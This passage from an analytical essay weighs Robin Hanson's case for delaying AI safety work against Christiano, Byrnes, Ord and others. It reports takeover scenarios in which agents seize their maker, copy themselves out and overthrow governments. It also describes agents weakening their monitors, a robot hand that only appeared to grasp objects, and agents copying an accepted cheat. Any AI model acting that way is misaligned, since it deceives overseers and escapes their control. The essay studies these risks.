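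Setting those numbers would be difficult because nobody knows how many near misses would turn into catastrophes. If one in a hundred led to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, each near miss would carry an expected cost of $10 billion, and the punitive damages should be about that much. A large AI company could perhaps pay that. If the ratio were one in ten, the damages should be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. A company whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would never pay at all. One of Hanson's readers at first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on AGI, but came to prefer it to a ban, with the most ambitious laboratories insured for $10 billion to $100 billion.

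Insurers also need accidents to be reasonably independent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100 million. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 billion, and will very rarely see more than twenty. If they all use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the average cost is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $100 billion bill. The spread of general models, each doing many jobs for many customers, makes such simultaneous failures more likely than they would be with the specialised systems Hanson expected.

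In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the insurers asking American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from policies. Their requests strengthen the case for making insurance compulsory, as Hanson wants, but also suggest that firms may struggle to buy it.

Courts already have many AI cases before them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, 2026). These suits concern harm to the chatbot's users. They will test whether courts can make an AI company pay for ordinary injuries, but we can learn little from them about liability for an AI that has escaped its owner's control.

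### Worrying without foom

Hanson was puzzled that some people rejected foom but still thought AI risk was urgent. Paul Christiano had already given one answer in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways things could go wrong without a sudden leap.

In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, so those goals crowd out the ones that matter. Police forces, for example, might get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. Competition doesn't correct the problem because each system does what its owner rewards it for, and a company that focuses more on the measure may even outcompete its rivals. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, even though no AI seizes power.

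In the second, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well while they are weak because that helps them gain influence. Then a war or another shock causes a few automated systems to fail, their failures disrupt others, and people find they cannot regain control. Hanson's remedy of replacing a system that misbehaves would come too late, because so many would be misbehaving at once.

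In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a version of the first story, arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI improved only gradually and no AI ever tried to take power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That dependence disappears as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all these roles. Competition drives the process, because a firm that refuses on principle to replace its staff with AI loses business to firms that make the switch.

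Hanson could reply that people who no longer work can still live well on what they own, as retired people do now. This depends on the law continuing to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues would say that states have protected citizens partly because they needed them, and they point to governments funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a few unusual countries, and some oil states treat their citizens generously.

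By November 2026 Christiano was warning of a much more immediate danger. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued on its current course.

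Because this warning assumes a very rapid takeoff, it answers Hanson's puzzle less well than the 2019 essay. But it challenges his claim that one owner's loss of control hardly threatens others. In Häggström's (2026) summary of the scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of agents takes over the company that made it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then seize the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the government. Christiano also thought rivalry would make it harder to stop. If a company held back a dangerous system, someone might steal it, because laboratories' security is too weak.

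His figures are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. Even if he is right about the danger, safety work done years earlier might not have reduced it.

### Cultural drift

Hanson treats cultural drift, the third worry on his list, as a problem of change in general. Carlsmith reads him as arguing that human values would drift a long way even without AI. They have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and Hanson thinks this happened mostly through competition, accident and economic change, and only a little through reasoning. He then asks why we should try to control AIs' values when we are glad that the Greeks did not control ours.

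Carlsmith thought this was the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad not to have been replaced by someone with different values, even beings who want as much suffering as possible. He preferred to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us after careful reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, abolishing it was progress by Aristotle's own standards. If Hanson is right that reasoning has little to do with how values change, we should expect to find the future horrifying even after reflection, which seems a reason to want more control over it. Carlsmith was uneasy about that conclusion, and credited Hanson with noticing how much trying to shape AIs' values resembles trying to shape those of future people.

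AI might still deserve special attention, for two reasons. First, if the economy doubled every few months, changes that used to take generations would happen in a few years, leaving people less time to notice a mistake and reverse it. Second, past cultures changed through people, who had to live with the results, but customs could spread among AIs without suiting any human.

Vaid's experiments give limited evidence of how well such customs last. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In the large networks, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

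## Does safety work done early pay off?

Hanson's third premise is that work on controlling AI requires knowing the details of real systems, and that money saved now will pay for more of that work later.

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Hanson supported the first half of this with an analogy. He wrote that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the organisations, weapons and other technology of the twentieth century.

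The example is persuasive mainly because the gap is four centuries. People can do more when they are closer to the event. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, had control rods and an emergency shutdown from the start, although nobody had seen a reactor run. The team understood the physics and had taken measurements on about thirty smaller piles, none of which could sustain a chain reaction. As Hanson would expect, the team worked with real hardware, but it designed the controls before the dangerous system existed.

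### "At least a century"

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. AI researchers usually estimated forty or fifty years in surveys. Hanson distrusted those estimates because researchers gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask them how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, since they knew its unsolved problems in detail.

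With that much time left, he thought it made no sense to build up a field of AI safety researchers. He compared it to founding a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. He also expected problems to become visible in time. Cars crash one at a time, so engineers can learn from small accidents. Engineers need a specific design to study failures that have never happened, as when they work out what would follow if any part, or any pair of parts, of a nuclear plant broke.

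Hanson still wanted some people to think about AI risk, if only to notice when it was time for more. He said ten people might be enough, and a hundred probably would be. He worried more about the many people outside research who talked about little else. He feared that if they kept raising the alarm too early, the public would ignore them when the danger was real.

The interviewers told Hanson that some researchers, including Christiano, were developing safety methods for AI built with the techniques of the day. He conceded that he had no objection to this strategy if those techniques could produce broad human-level AI within twenty years, but he thought that unlikely. Seven years later it looks much more plausible, now that general models built on neural networks come close to some definitions of AGI.

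### Byrnes's reply

In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed with almost all of the interview. He agreed that there would be more safety work to do once people were building AGI, but he listed problems that researchers could already make progress on. One was how to make AGI safe if developers built it with methods similar to the deep reinforcement learning of 2019, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models, so that problem was well chosen.

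Byrnes also thought that chances to make important decisions were already passing, because the research being done then would determine what kind of AGI people ended up with, and some kinds would be harder to control than others. The world could fairly easily agree to avoid a dangerous line of research while it was decades from success, but agreement would be nearly impossible once working code was on the internet.

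This argument holds only if researchers can influence those decisions, and the record is not encouraging. One question on Byrnes's list was whether to build agents at all, or only tools and systems that answer questions. Safety researchers had discussed this for years, and AI companies then built agents because customers wanted them.

His strongest point is that people can see warning signs, and even reproduce a system's misbehavior, without knowing how to fix it. He imagined AI improving gradually over ten or twenty years while accidents got worse. People would try many remedies, but some would fail and others would make the AI less useful. Some countries would regulate while others carried on. If AGI takes N years and safety research takes N + 5, people are in trouble even if AI improves gradually.

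If the research is needed in N years and takes L years, it has to start within N − L years. Hanson's car engineers can wait for crashes because each crash is small and repairs take much less time than cars take to spread. Nobody knows L for advanced AI, and Byrnes pointed out that nobody has shown that a solution exists.

### The investment argument with numbers

The strength of the investment argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* depends on how long people wait. As an illustration, suppose a donor can spend a sum on safety research today or invest it for t years at an annual return r. Waiting is better if

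(1 + r)^t × e × p > 1

where e is how much a dollar of research achieves later compared with now, and p is the chance that later is not too late.

At a 5 per cent return, the sum grows about 131-fold in a century but only 1.22-fold in four years, roughly the time since Hanson's post. The last two columns give the lowest p at which waiting is better.

| Years of waiting | Growth of the fund | Lowest p if e = 1 | Lowest p if e = 2 |
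|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 131 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 4.3 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 82% | 41% |

Someone who expects AGI in a century should therefore wait even if there is a 99 per cent chance of being too late, but someone who expects it in four years should wait only if they are fairly sure of having time, or if research will soon become much more productive. A better investment makes only a limited difference to the four-year case, because even at 20 per cent a year, which shares in AI companies could have earned, the fund would only double.

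Over short periods, then, interest matters much less than e, and the case for waiting depends on how much researchers gain from having real systems to study. If they could achieve ten times as much per dollar in four years, waiting would be better when p is above about 8 per cent.

Experts disagree widely about how much time is left. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will still work once AI exceeds human level. In the 2024 debate, by contrast, Hanson said it was "not at all crazy" to think people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

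### Training people and working in sequence

The formula assumes that money can buy research at any time. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why it often can't.

Ord agreed with Hanson about direct research. He called the problem nearsightedness, because people see a threat less clearly the further off it is. They may study the wrong risk, choose the wrong approach, or do by hand what later tools will make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done too early is worth less than a tenth of what it would be later.

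Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. A researcher who trains early in a career uses the skills for longer, and people who join a field early can recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that such work, or work that points people in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much now. If that means ten times as much as the same work done in thirty years, e is 0.1, and a fund growing at 5 per cent a year would buy less than half as much by waiting until then.

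Donors who save their money for later also need experts to hire when they spend it. If they had waited until 2026, they would have had to hire from a small group of people, some of whom learned the subject on projects that Hanson would have postponed. Rising salaries would have used up part of the return on their savings.

Some research also has to be done in order. If a method takes five stages of two years each, and each depends on the one before, it takes ten years whatever the budget. Ord was least certain about this point. He said examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and he saw no clear way to weigh that head start against the risk of working on the wrong problem.

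He advised spending the next decade, which ended in 2024, mainly on training, growth and choosing a direction, and doing more of the specific research after that. He based this on surveys that gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. He also wanted some technical research at the start, to show whether the risk was credible and to attract academics to the field. Hanson's hundred people could have done part of this, but they could not have trained many successors.

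### Two early research programmes

The best-known success of early safety work is learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted an AI system to learn tasks that people can judge but find hard to define, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

The system showed a person two short clips of its behaviour and asked which was better. A second neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

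e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance. The first system then practised to earn high scores, and people compared more clips as it improved. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

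This counts against waiting for risky systems, because the robots and video games of 2017 posed no danger. But Christiano and colleagues learned from real systems. OpenAI reported at the time that one simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Theorists could have predicted that a system might fool the people judging it, but the experiment gave them an example to study.

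It is harder to say how much the head start was worth. AI companies might have invented the method anyway once they needed it. The method also made chatbots more useful, which may have sped up the development that safety researchers were trying to get ahead of. And it does not solve the harder problem of training systems whose work people cannot judge. When Shapira pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted this, Hanson was not especially concerned. He said companies readily admit to problems with hypothetical future products because it makes them look responsible.

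The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, started much further from real systems, by studying idealised agents. Its researchers asked, for example, how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave an elegant answer in *Logical Induction* (2016), but AI companies do not use it to control their models.

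MIRI began another programme in 2017, and wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the programme had "largely failed". In 2024 MIRI ended its work on idealised agents, explaining that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had become more pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available.

Hanson could fairly take this as support, since MIRI spent years on abstract descriptions of systems and produced little that developers could use. But MIRI stopped in 2024 because it thought time was short, which would also have been a reason to start sooner. We can't estimate the average value of early work from two famous programmes, but they suggest that it is more useful when researchers can experiment on simple systems similar to the ones they worry about.

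### Have the warning signs appeared?

Hanson wrote in March 2023 that he would rather continue on the current path and work harder on controls once people could better see "concrete serious control problems". He expected the transition to take about a decade, which he thought would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to find alignment problems. He added that chatbots were an odd reason for alarm, because they were quite unlike self-improving agents with hidden intentions.

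AI companies have since released agents, and some agents have weakened the monitoring meant to catch them or broken into a government data portal. The damage so far has been small, so whether these problems are serious is open to argument. But Hanson's reason for waiting was that researchers lacked details, and they now have working agents, logs of the agents' misbehaviour and the means to repeat it in tests. His reason for waiting therefore no longer applies to agents like today's, though researchers still lack such details about systems far more capable than people.

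In the 2024 debate, Hanson named a different sign, one that would make him worry about AI risk itself. He would watch for a substantial rise in the rate at which AI automates job tasks, along with rising revenue for the companies supplying the AI. He would then look at where the change was fastest. In 2019, he also told AI Impacts that he could change his mind if one innovation made a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals.

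OpenAI's revenue grew by 200 to 300 per cent in 2025 and Anthropic's by around 800 per cent, according to *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Software companies' growth rates usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. A commenter on *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, a thread on LessWrong, cited press reports that OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and was earning at a rate of $25 billion a year by February 2026.

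That is still less than 0.1 per cent of American output, and some of it comes from people who use chatbots for fun. Firms have also been slow to reorganise work around AI, so the other half of Hanson's test is harder to judge. Hanson does not appear to have said in 2025 or 2026 whether he thinks either condition has been met.

Even a clear signal might come late. If revenue of $25 billion tripled every year, it would reach 5 per cent of American output in less than four years. Shapira compared people who wait for economic data to tigers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The tigers might have had decades of warning, but a species needs hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. People can respond much faster than that, so the analogy is exaggerated, but Shapira was right to compare the length of the warning with the time needed to act on it. In *An Economic Perspective on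 the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) was also less willing than Hanson to rely on warnings. He argued that people must try to understand AI's effects in advance, or they might discover the harm too late to prevent it.

### The dispute over slowing AI

Slowing AI would give researchers more time with real systems, but Hanson opposes it. People who want to slow AI greatly often argue that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies doing so. In March 2023 he objected that this assumes the same progress would still come, only later, and he fears it might never come. He wrote that regulation inspired by nuclear nightmares has kept the world from most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years, and that vague fears have stopped other promising technologies altogether. He also thought that a worldwide slowdown might need a dangerous degree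 of central control.

Nuclear power is a warning about restricting a technology out of fear, but high construction costs also held it back, and France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity. The example gives more reason to worry about open-ended restrictions than about short delays.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of Christiano's co-authors in 2017, proposed something in between in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that Amodei listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He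 opposes a general pause.

A three-month wait is far from the permanent halt that Hanson fears, and it would come when there is a real system to study. The power to block training is closer to his nuclear example, because officials could keep using it long after the original danger had passed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). If he is right and the rules mostly protect the leading companies, they would also weaken the competition that Hanson relies on to keep AI in check.

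Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Rivals can keep working while one company waits, so a rule that bound every company would probably postpone those capabilities longer. However, enforcing it abroad would require some of the central control that Hanson wants to avoid.
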